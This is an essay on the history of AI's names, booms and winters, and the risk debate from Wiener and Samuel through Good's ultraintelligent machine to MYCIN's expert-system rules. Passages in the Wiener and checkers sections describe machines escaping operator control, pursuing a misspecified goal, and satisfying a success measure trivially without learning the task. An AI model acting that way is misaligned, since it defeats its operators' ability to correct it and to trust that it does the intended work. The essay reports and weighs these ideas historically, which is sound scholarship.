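# The changing names of artificial intelligence and the argument about its risks

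## What names, booms and winters are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with making machines do things that seem to need intelligence when people do them, such as proving theorems, recognizing speech or holding a conversation. The phrase dates from 1955, when John McCarthy, a young professor at Dartmouth College, used it in a proposal for a summer workshop. Since then researchers, companies and governments have sold, funded and feared much the same technologies under other names, including expert systems, machine learning, big data, cognitive computing, artificial general intelligence and frontier AI. Since 29 September 2026 the executive branch of the US government has called all of these technologies "Super Intelligence".

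Funding and prestige for AI have also risen and fallen. The good times are called booms, and a period when both fall sharply is called an "AI winter". People have worried about AI throughout, but their fears have changed from mass unemployment to racist software and, more recently, human extinction.

It is hard to tell how much the names affected the argument about risks, because names tend to change at the same time as the technology, the funders and the news. "Artificial intelligence" may remind people of HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, while "knowledge-based system" brings to mind a filing cabinet. But when the argument changes after a new name is adopted, the cause may be something other than the name.

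### Four things that go by one name

The sentence "AI collapsed in the late 1980s" could be about a technique, a label, a community or money. A technique is a method for getting a computer to do something. A label is the name under which people present that work to funders, customers and the public. The community is the people who use the label and go to each other's conferences.

These often change independently of one another, as the history of neural networks shows. A neural network is a web of simple units whose connections a computer strengthens or weakens until the output fits a set of examples. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, traces that history in *Between the Booms* (2024), one of five columns he wrote for the magazine Communications of the ACM. McCarthy's proposal listed "neuron nets" as a topic, so the technique started out under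 the AI label. By the 1980s the AI community had dropped it from the textbooks. Researchers in engineering and psychology departments kept working on it under labels such as "pattern recognition" and "machine learning". Large amounts of funding arrived in the 2010s, mostly for "machine learning" and "deep learning", and neural-network researchers started calling their work AI again only after that.

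Giving existing work a new name, or moving an old name onto new work, is relabeling. Neural networks have been through both.

People can use a label for their work to promise more than the work delivers, since a program that stacks imaginary blocks is easier to fund as a step toward machine intelligence. They can use it to include, so that robot builders and chess programmers with few methods in common can share a conference and a budget. They can also use it to exclude, as the textbook writers did with neural networks. But the label later affects what outsiders blame when the work fails. If something sold as a thinking machine fails, critics can ask whether machines can think at all, whereas a failure in a payroll program is treated as a bug. The historian Jon Agar found this in the British argument over the Lighthill report of 1973, an official attack on AI research. As Haigh summarizes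 Agar in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), blurry categories let researchers turn narrow results into vast promises, then left them exposed when someone challenged the connection.

### AI as a brand

Haigh bases his history of AI on its label. He argues that AI is best studied as a brand, which people have attached since 1955 to what the abstract of a talk in Vienna, *Artificial Intelligence: The Brand That Wouldn't Die*, calls "a rotating cast of technologies". He took this approach partly to solve a writing problem, which he explains on the web page for his *AI History Project*. Talk of imminent revolution has persisted since the 1950s, but AI's technologies, applications, funders and research questions have had very little continuity, so a historian needs something else to connect the story.

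Haigh does not mean "brand" as an insult. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand* (2023), he points out that the history of computing also has brand-like qualities, as in a sense do all academic fields, though the term AI is unusually vague. The slides compare it with commercial brands, which mark ownership, sell things, let buyers judge a product by its family without inspecting it, and can outlast everything they were first attached to.

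The best evidence for this is a pair of route-finding algorithms, which Haigh discusses in *Conjoined Twins* (2023). In 1968 a team at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a method they developed so that a robot called Shakey could plan its routes. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already devised a closely related one. Both methods work outward from the starting point and always extend the most promising partial route next. Dijkstra's ranks each point *n* by *g(n)*, the length of the best route found so far from the start to *n*. A* ranks it by *g(n) + h(n)*, where *h(n)* estimates the distance still to go. If *h(n)* is zero everywhere, A* becomes Dijkstra's method. Yet A* counts as AI, and its creators became prominent in the AI community, while Dijkstra's algorithm is not associated with AI. An AI researcher could reply that the estimate *h(n)* is the intelligent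 part, but that seems a small difference on which to base a discipline.

Speech recognition is a similar case, with money involved. ARPA, the research agency of the US military, classified its 1970s speech program as AI. IBM also had a group working on speech recognition that decade, but Haigh reports that the company did not think of the work as AI. This case is weaker evidence because IBM's methods really were different. They relied on statistics from large bodies of text, while the AI researchers wanted to write down knowledge of language.

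The brand idea has problems. A commercial brand has an owner who can stop other people using it, but nobody owns "AI". A shared goal can also hold a field together while its methods change completely, just as medicine remained a single field after doctors gave up bloodletting. Haigh partly concedes this, stressing that from the 1960s to the 1980s AI was also an ordinary academic field with journals, textbooks and lab assignments, some of which he did as a student. The linguist Emily Bender goes further than Haigh in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), denying that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near at hand. *Histories of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an introduction to a collection of historical research, warns that focusing on particular technical systems hides the broader developments that AI belongs to. The brand account seems strongest as a description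 of what stayed the same while the techniques changed, but it is much less convincing as a claim that AI was only a name.

Haigh also argues that the name AI makes warnings about the technology's risks more persuasive. In 2023 hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025) asks readers to imagine that neural-network researchers had never taken the name AI back. If the warning had been about "large language models", the systems behind chatbots, people would have asked how these could kill us all. The name AI makes that question less likely because audiences already know the idea from films like *The Terminator*.

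It's a good line, but it is a thought experiment with no data behind it. Haigh also wrote it believing that chatbots were only faking their reasoning, a belief that has dated badly. People may well be afraid of a capable enough machine whatever it is called.

### One winter or two

In the standard story, AI has had two winters, the first usually dated from 1974 to 1980. Researchers had promised too much. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations in much less than 25 years. By the early 1970s, funders had noticed that this wasn't happening. British support collapsed after the Lighthill report, and ARPA stopped giving out money with few conditions. A new boom followed in the 1980s, built on expert systems, programs that reason with if-then rules written down from human specialists. That market crashed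 toward the end of the decade and brought on the second winter. The word "winter" spread only after a conference panel in 1984, so people apply it to the 1970s in hindsight.

Haigh looked for the 1970s winter in membership figures and other data but could not find it. SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years, it had 3,500. Its membership had grown more than fivefold in nine years, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than half. The international AI conference of 1977 drew nearly 1,000 people, and Google's counts of phrases in books show "artificial intelligence" becoming steadily more common through the decade.

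None of these numbers measures funding. Joining an interest group shows curiosity and a willingness to pay a fee. The count of phrases in books includes a series of books that attacked AI. American membership rolls are also a poor guide to Britain, where the Lighthill report had its main effect. There is real support for the standard story in the history of funding. Congress passed a law in 1973 that barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose, and American funding for machine translation had already dried up after a damning report in 1966. Haigh accepts that any ARPA cuts hit a few famous labs hardest, such as those at MIT and Stanford. He argues that because people from those labs gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, their bad decade came to be remembered as the whole field's.

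Much of this dispute disappears when funding and community are considered separately. Funding tightened at a few rich labs while the community grew and the label spread. If a winter requires a general fall in both funding and prestige, Haigh has the stronger argument for the United States, but his figures don't settle the question for Britain.

Hardly anyone disputes the later winter. Haigh calls it the real one in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) and describes it as a two-decade slump. *Between the Booms* reports that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from a peak in 1986 and did not hit bottom until around 1999. By 2010, references to AI in books were at less than a third of their peak. People who ran the field's American society, the AAAI, remember it the same way. In *Whither AI* (2005), Barbara Grosz recalled that in 1993–95 the euphoria was over and members were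 still worrying about a winter.

Even these attendance figures need careful interpretation. Bruce Buchanan, a former secretary-treasurer of the AAAI, recalled in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (2005) that the expert-systems boom had swollen attendance at the national conference and its trade show, so some of the people who stopped coming when the market collapsed were presumably vendors, not researchers. Haigh saw no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The date of the recovery also depends on who counts as an AI researcher. By the time attendance had recovered, in the early 2010s, it was spread over about a dozen conferences, including ones on neural networks and computer vision.

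### The AI effect and the hype cycle

Counting is hard partly because of the "AI effect": people tend to stop calling a thing AI once it works. People usually trace the idea to Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who came up with "Tesler's Theorem" around 1970. Most people quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but his *CV* gives the original as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Tesler was talking about human pride rather than a research field. Many people define humanity partly by its intelligence, so they don't count anything a machine or an animal can do as intelligence.

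Chess is a standard example. Programs on phones now beat grandmasters, and the public has concluded that chess doesn't take intelligence. Haigh offers a less psychological reason for this kind of reclassification. AI's founders defined their job as programming what existing methods could not do, so every advance in ordinary methods narrowed their field. Some of the reclassification may also be correct, since chess programs win by methods that look nothing like human thought.

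If software loses the AI label once it works, as the AI effect suggests, people will treat the harm it does in daily use as a computer problem, and "AI risk" will come to mean whatever machines might do in the future. But the effect is only a tendency, and recently the opposite happened with neural networks, which regained the AI label after they started working.

The other popular tool for describing booms is the hype cycle, a chart that the consulting firm Gartner has published since 1995. It plots expectations of a technology against time. Expectations climb from a "technology trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then climb more gently up a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". People use the chart for AI because an AI winter looks a lot like the trough.

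The main criticism is that many technologies never follow the curve, which always ends in recovery, because they die after the hype. The curve also has no fixed time scale, so an analyst can explain away any failure as a technology that is still in its trough. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas of disputed practicality, and startups with university connections sold both at around the same time. An investor could not have used the curve to predict that relational databases would become standard equipment in business while the expert-system industry collapsed.

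The problem is worse for AI because the name referred to different techniques in different booms. The AI that crashed in the 1980s ran on hand-written rules, while the AI that boomed in the 2010s and 2020s learned from data. The name became popular again, but the rule-based technique mostly did not.

### Four kinds of risk

"AI risk" is as baggy a phrase as "AI". It covers at least four different worries:

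- **Malfunction:** the system does its job badly. The lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a legal brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up, an episode that Haigh blames partly on the name, because people expect an "artificial intelligence" to look things up.
- **Misuse:** the system works, and somebody uses it to do harm, for instance by faking a video to commit fraud.
- **Social harm:** the system does what its owner wants and other people pay for it, through discrimination or lost jobs.
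- **Loss of control:** people can no longer correct or stop the system.

The categories overlap. A hiring program that turns down women may have a bug, or it may be copying its owner's past decisions perfectly. ARPA paid for much of early AI, and military work is even harder to classify, because a general may see a weapon that hits its target as a success while a pacifist sees it as misuse. Sorting the harms is still useful because different people pay to prevent different ones. A company has reason to fix malfunctions because customers complain about them, but much less reason to study the jobs its product destroys.

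A risk becomes credible when leading researchers, funders or officials treat it as worth working on or regulating. Credibility describes their judgment, not the machine, and they can take an imaginary risk seriously or overlook a real one for decades.

### What a claim about names has to beat

Any change of name raises three questions: which risks became credible afterwards, who paid for work on them, and how doubters described the concern. The doubters' wording matters because it shows what they thought they were opposing. Haigh, for example, calls the 2023 extinction warning "critihype", a term he takes from the scholar Lee Vinsel, arguing that it makes the industry's products seem more important than anything else. His complaint is about marketing rather than engineering.

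If a new name arrives along with a new fear, there are at least four other explanations to rule out before crediting the name. The machines may have become more capable, as when a neural network called AlexNet won a 2012 image-recognition contest by a wide margin. There may have been a widely reported accident. A new funder may have arrived with its own priorities, or an existing one may have changed its terms. Or politics may have shifted for reasons that have little to do with computers. For example, Congress put limits on ARPA in 1973 because of Vietnam-era worry about military power in universities, and fear of Japanese competition brought back public funding in the 1980s.

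A loss of funding can also lead to a new name, because researchers who lose their funding have an obvious motive to call their work something else.

Good evidence for the power of a name would be a case where only the name changed, or where two groups did the same work at the same time under different names and only one frightened people. The two route-finding algorithms come fairly close, but they can't show whether a name affects fear, because people have never much feared route planners.

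## From cybernetics to artificial intelligence, 1955 to 1976

When McCarthy wrote his proposal in 1955, the best-known science of thinking machines was cybernetics. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had named it in a 1948 book and defined it as the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the gap between what it is doing and what it should be doing and corrects itself, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating. Wiener came to the idea through wartime work on anti-aircraft guns, which must aim at where a plane will be.

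Cyberneticians thought that similar loops explained how brains, bodies and societies regulate themselves, and some of them built machines to demonstrate it. In Britain, Ross Ashby made the Homeostat, a device that adapted to disturbances, and Grey Walter built two robot tortoises called Elmer and Elsie. The name caught on quickly, and a series of conferences on "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems" put "Cybernetics" at the front of its title after Wiener's book came out. According to a review in Technology and Society of a history by Ronald Kline, social scientists took up cybernetics in ways Wiener came to disapprove of. Kline's book has chapters called "The Cybernetics Craze" and "Cybernetics in Crisis".

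*Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011) uses unpublished archives to investigate the origins of McCarthy's workshop, and describes its relationship to the older fields as complex. McCarthy's own account was simpler, though it changed over the years.

### Naming the Dartmouth project

Before the workshop, McCarthy had edited a book of papers with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that Shannon wanted a modest title, which ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. They settled on *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the submitted papers pedestrian, and he blamed the title for attracting mathematicians interested in little besides abstract machines. For the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast", so he chose "artificial intelligence".

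He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase before. A reader of Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* pointed to a possible precedent in a 1951 science-fiction magazine, where a giant metal robot has "an artificial intelligence equal to the human".

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their seven topics included language, neuron nets and "self-improvement", which they expected of a truly intelligent machine. They did not discuss whether self-improvement might be dangerous, and their statement of the project did not mention Wiener or cybernetics.

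Some of the guests disliked the new name. *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (Artzi, 2025) quotes Margaret Boden's history of cognitive science, which lists the rival names at the meeting as cybernetics, automata studies, machine intelligence and "complex information processing". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred "complex information processing" and kept using it for years.

In a late-1980s book review quoted by Haigh, McCarthy gave another reason for inventing the term, which was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He had wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him. He also thought the cyberneticians' focus on analog feedback was a mistake.

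This is good evidence of how McCarthy felt about Wiener, but he wrote it about thirty years after the event. When the writer Pamela McCorduck interviewed him in the 1970s, he explained the name as a way to get away from automata theory. He may have had both motives. The name did not exclude cybernetic ideas, though, since neuron nets were on the agenda and both Ashby and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who had chaired the cybernetics conferences, visited that summer.

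McCarthy believed the name had helped AI. When he and Marvin Minsky asked MIT for an AI laboratory in 1958, he recalled, they met enthusiasm instead of a blank stare. He added that the organizations which held out longest against the name hadn't contributed much. That claim is odd because Newell and Simon were holdouts, and by McCarthy's own account theirs was one of only two groups at Dartmouth with results from working programs.

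### Wiener's warning

Wiener was worried about machines before the name AI existed. In 1949 the New York Times asked him for an essay on the coming machine age, then rejected his drafts. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, which is unsympathetic to Wiener, describes a surviving draft in which he compared machines to genies. He wrote that they would do what people asked for, not what people should have asked for.

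Wiener published the full argument in the journal Science in May 1960, as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He began by attacking the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody put in, so that people can always step in and change its course. He thought learning machines had already disproved this. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, a checkers program could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

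Wiener then argued that a machine can escape its operators' control without being smarter than they are, because it can finish a task before they understand what it is doing. He accepted that people might eventually be able to work out any machine's behavior, but that understanding may come too late, as when a driver notices a wall only after hitting it. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient whose muscles work but who can't stand up because no signals tell him where his limbs are.

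Wiener also warned that a machine could do harm by pursuing the goal it was given. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, it may bankrupt him with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games may win on points and destroy the country it was supposed to defend, if the rules for winning leave out what the country's people want. Neither machine has to malfunction or want anything for this to happen. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

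Wiener also made a looser argument from slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. This is the weakest part of the article, since a human slave already has desires of his own, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would get them.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in Science that September, under Wiener's title with the words "A Refutation" added. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from them by following the programmer's rules. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he held, a machine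 puts out only what has been put into it. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise either believed in magic or believed that human will was an illusion too.

Samuel's reply answers the slavery argument well, but it is a much weaker answer to the bottle factory example. Wiener could have agreed with Samuel about where the machine's intentions come from, because his complaint was that the owner had put in the wrong one. Samuel's term "subsidiary" is also broad. If a program works out for itself how to pursue a goal, the programmer may have no idea what its subsidiary intentions will be.

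The two men's views had once been closer. Commenting on an older Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) approvingly quoted Wiener's 1952 description of the dangers of machines as "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this still held, and that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation. But in 1960 Wiener was describing much the same danger, a machine that faithfully embodies its owner's stupidity.

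### What the checkers program did

Both men were arguing about a real program, so it's possible to check them against it. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), described how it worked. The program looked a few moves ahead, assumed that its opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine, and gave each resulting position a score. In the more advanced version the score had roughly this form:

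*score = P + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆*

*P* measures the machine's advantage in pieces. Each *f* measures some other feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each *w* is that feature's weight. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, from which the program chose 16 to use at a time. The program also set their weights, including whether each feature should count for or against a position.

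The program learned by comparing the score it had given the board at its previous move with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current position. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had raised the old score and less to those that had lowered it. For practice, a version called Alpha, which adjusted its weights as it played, faced a version called Beta, which kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's scoring system.

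Samuel did not let the program change *P*. He explained that somebody has to fix the sign of this term because it defines the machine's task. If the programmer reverses the sign, the program plays to lose its pieces, and practice can only make it better at losing them.

This supports both men. As Samuel insisted, the goal came from him, and no amount of learning would have produced a different one. But a single wrong sign would have given him a machine that became steadily better at the wrong game, which was Wiener's worry. A footnote in Samuel's paper contains an even better example. His learning procedure adjusted the program so that its early scores would match its later ones. A program could do this perfectly by counting the squares on the checkerboard, which never change, and learn nothing about checkers. Samuel noticed that a machine could satisfy his measure of success in this way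 without doing what he wanted, and he prevented it by including *P*.

The claim that nothing comes out except what went in also seems doubtful. Samuel wrote that the correct weights and signs were unknown when he started. During the first 28 games of self-play, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and he called the learning "quite erratic". He had supplied the list of features and the learning procedure, but he could not have written down the result in advance.

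Wiener overstated his case in other ways. He wrote that these machines "most definitely escape" from their maker's completely effective control, yet Samuel could stop his program, inspect its weights and return it to an earlier state. The program typically took about 30 seconds over a move. At one stage, decent amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and after 28 games it still hadn't learned to win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. Years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported great improvement but admitted that the program still could not outplay masters. The University of Alberta's web page *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* blames publicity about the program for the false impression that checkers was a solved game.

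Samuel had the stronger argument on the narrow question of where a machine's purposes come from, but Wiener had the stronger one on the wider question, because people can give a machine a purpose and still fail to foresee what it will lead to. However, Wiener had no machine for which the difference between supplying a purpose and foreseeing its results mattered much.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

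I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined such a machine in his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

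Good's argument goes further than Wiener's. Wiener's machines are dangerous because they are fast and literal, even when they are fairly stupid. Good's machine creates a problem of control because it is better than people at everything, including making its successors. The argument also assumes that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the process going, which Good did not prove.

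Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but his article did not lead to a research program on controlling one. Part of the reason may be that Good didn't ask for one. He opened by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he mentioned the problem of control only in a clause at the end of a sentence. Researchers interested in control also had little to experiment on in 1965 beyond programs such as checkers players. Advocates of AI safety revived Good's argument decades later.

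### Who paid, and what they worried about

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the Dartmouth workshop. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy requested $13,500 for two months, and the foundation's Robert Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks, hoping that McCarthy would not think the foundation "overcautious".

After that, most of the money was military. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, which he finished in 1960, Minsky acknowledged support from the Army, Navy and Air Force, including the Office of Naval Research. ARPA soon became the main funder. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) gives much of the credit for this to predictions that Simon and Newell published in 1958. They wrote that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The mathematician Richard Bellman called such statements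 "magnificent" but "not scientific writing".

McCarthy remembered the funding differently. He credited J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had complained that the military was building huge command systems without supporting the science behind them. ARPA then hired Licklider to run an office for that science. McCarthy's explanation is more convincing because Licklider arrived in 1962, four years after the predictions. Simon and Newell were also still calling their work "complex information processing" when they made those predictions, so their overpromising didn't depend on the name AI.

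None of these funders is known to have paid for research on keeping a machine under its operators' control. The risk that officials took seriously was unemployment, which people discussed under the name "cybernation", a blend of "cybernetics" and "automation". Garvey reports that a US Department of Labor bibliography listed more than 800 publications from 1956 to 1963 on the effects of automation and related technology. President Kennedy called technological unemployment the major domestic challenge of the decade, and in 1964 President Johnson set up a national commission on the subject.

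The fear faded in the late 1960s because, Garvey argues, the promised machines hadn't arrived. The economy must have helped too, since US unemployment fell below 4 percent in 1966, and people are less likely to fear a jobless future when employers are short of workers.

Fears of machines taking over did reach the press. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in Fortune magazine, opened with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice. Burck reassured readers much as Samuel had, by saying that a computer's conclusions follow from its data and its program.

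### Doubters of two kinds

Most critics of AI in this period thought that it wouldn't work, not that it was dangerous. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, compared it to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded largely by the Air Force. He argued that AI researchers kept getting quick results on simple problems and then stalling on harder ones. In his view, a chess player notices that one part of the board looks interesting instead of checking thousands of moves. People likewise understand an ambiguous sentence because they know the situation they're in. Dreyfus doubted that programmers could reduce this sort of understanding to explicit rules, and he expanded the argument into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

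Some of the replies to Dreyfus were personal. In 1967 he lost a chess game to a program from MIT, which delighted people in the AI laboratory there. Seymour Papert, who helped lead the laboratory, wrote a long rebuttal called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" and a section headed "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates". McCarthy had a more useful general answer to philosophers, which was to ask them to name the easiest task they thought a computer could not do. Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules has held up much better than his doubts about computers, because later machines learned from data to do things he had doubted they could do.

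In 1973 James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics, reported on artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* explains that the council's head asked him for the survey to help it decide on grant applications. Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of automating particular industrial or scientific tasks and of using computers to study the brain, but he attacked the work on general-purpose robots that was supposed to connect the two. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion": the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so quickly with the size of the problem that methods which succeed on toy examples fail on real ones.

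McCarthy replied that Lighthill had left out AI's main scientific task, studying problem-solving apart from brains and applications. He also recalled asking Lighthill, at a televised debate, why AI researchers should give up after 20 years when physicists had failed to master turbulence in 100. Lighthill answered that the physicists should give up too, and McCarthy later wondered whether Lighthill had meant it.

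These attacks made it harder to take loss of control seriously. If Dreyfus was right, Good's machine would never exist, and there was no reason to pay anyone to prepare for it. Two funders, RAND and the Science Research Council, did commission criticism of AI, but they wanted to know whether the research was worth the money.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had a different objection. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the start of automated treatment. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give certain jobs to computers, even if computers can do them. These included jobs that depend on respect, understanding and love between people, such as therapy, and projects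 with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. His example of the second was speech recognition, which he expected governments to use to listen in on conversations.

In a chapter on programs too large for anyone to understand, Weizenbaum also quoted Wiener's 1960 article on human understanding lagging behind the machine, and added that what Wiener had described as a possibility had long since become reality. His examples were ordinary computer systems that many programmers had patched over the years, until their owners could no longer understand them. This could happen without the systems learning or being intelligent.

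McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title *An Unreasonable Book*. He called it moralistic and incoherent, and warned that moralizing which is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse. He thought that using a computer for therapy would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science could do it. This was a fair challenge, because Weizenbaum had not shown that a patient with no other help would be better off without the machine. But the argument became mostly personal. McCarthy connected the book with "new left" politics, and Weizenbaum replied that "new left" was now used the way "pinko" and "commie" had been.

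### Whether the name sidelined Wiener

Despite McCarthy's remark about avoiding Wiener, the new name does not seem to have kept Wiener's warning from the public. Wiener gave his fullest version four years after Dartmouth, in a leading scientific journal, and newspapers covered it. His last book on the subject, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), found a large audience, and *Man and Machine in the 1960s* credits it with helping to make cybernetic ideas more popular in that decade. AI researchers and their funders, however, did not act on the warning.

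Wiener's own choices contributed to that. After the war he refused to do military research and decided to move from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity" about the dangers of new technology, according to an autobiography quoted by IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017). This honorable decision put him outside the military research system that was about to pay for AI. He also broke with McCulloch and McCulloch's younger collaborators in the early 1950s, losing some of the colleagues best placed to carry on his work. He died in 1964, before AI had many students for him to influence.

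Other warnings about machines also did badly in this period, regardless of who gave them or what they called the field. This is the best reason to doubt that the name did the damage. Good had no quarrel with McCarthy and wasn't promoting cybernetics, but his argument produced no research program either. Weizenbaum worked at one of the main centers of AI, and his colleagues treated him as a traitor or a crank. Neither comparison is perfect, since Good was an outsider to the American laboratories and Weizenbaum was attacking his colleagues' morals.

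The new name made it easier for McCarthy to build a field that Wiener did not lead, and students trained in that field had less reason to read Wiener. But funders wanted machines that could do more, and the critics they listened to said that the machines could do very little. The best programs were losing to checkers masters, so researchers would have struggled to get funding for work on loss of control under any name.

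## Expert systems, 1980 to 1995

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, chose antibiotics about as well as medical specialists did. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, built it with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen and others, and they named it after the ending that many antibiotic names share. It became a standard example of an expert system, and its design helps explain why people who worked on these systems worried about bad advice and rarely about loss of control.

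MYCIN's two main parts were a knowledge base of rules about infections, which the team had worked out with specialists, and an inference engine that applied those rules to a patient. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the names "expert system" and "knowledge-based system" came into general use around 1975. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that people in the 1980s often promoted expert systems as a less controversial alternative to AI. The MYCIN team, however, openly defined an expert system as a kind of AI program.

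### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

By 1978 MYCIN had almost 500 rules. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives one that runs roughly like this:

*If the organism stains gram-positive, is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is streptococcus.*

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. A value of +1 means the conclusion is certain, −1 means it is ruled out, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence is evenly balanced.

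MYCIN worked backward from its goal. To identify an organism, it found the rules that could identify one and then checked their conditions by applying other rules or asking the doctor. If conditions were uncertain, it multiplied the certainty of the least certain one by the rule's own certainty factor. For example, one rule with a factor of 0.7 identified streptococcus by its stain, round shape and growth in chains. If the stain was certain, the shape had a certainty of 0.8 and the growth in chains had a certainty of 0.6, the rule supported streptococcus at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

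Often more than one rule supported the same conclusion. MYCIN combined two positive factors, *X* and *Y*, with the formula *X + Y(1 − X)*. Suppose the streptococcus rule applies at its full 0.7 and a second rule supports the same conclusion at 0.4:

*0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82*

The first rule leaves a gap between its conclusion and certainty, and the second rule closes 40 percent of that gap. The total is the same whatever the order of the rules, and it can never go above 1.

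The formula works best if each rule adds new evidence. Ten rules with a certainty factor of 0.2 each combine to about 0.89, which may be fair if they rely on independent clues but is far too high if they rely on versions of the same clue. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them.

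In practice this mattered less than one might expect. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a 1979 test in which two members of the group, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. Even when the only values left were 0, 0.5 and 1, the recommended treatment stayed the same in seven cases, although the list of suspected organisms changed in nine. One drug often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could be wrong about the cause and still recommend the right treatment, a tolerance for error that not many fields have.

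### Risk as a wrong or missing rule

Weizenbaum had complained about programs so heavily patched that nobody understood them. MYCIN was a good answer to this. A doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, or HOW to see which rules had established a fact. If the advice was bad, a specialist could trace the reasoning to the rule responsible and change it without rewriting the program. This made it natural to think of a dangerous system as one with a bad or missing rule, and to look for the fault by reading the rules.

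The Stanford group then automated some of the reading. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a later system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. The program looked for rules that gave different answers in the same situation, rules that duplicated each other, and situations that no rule covered.

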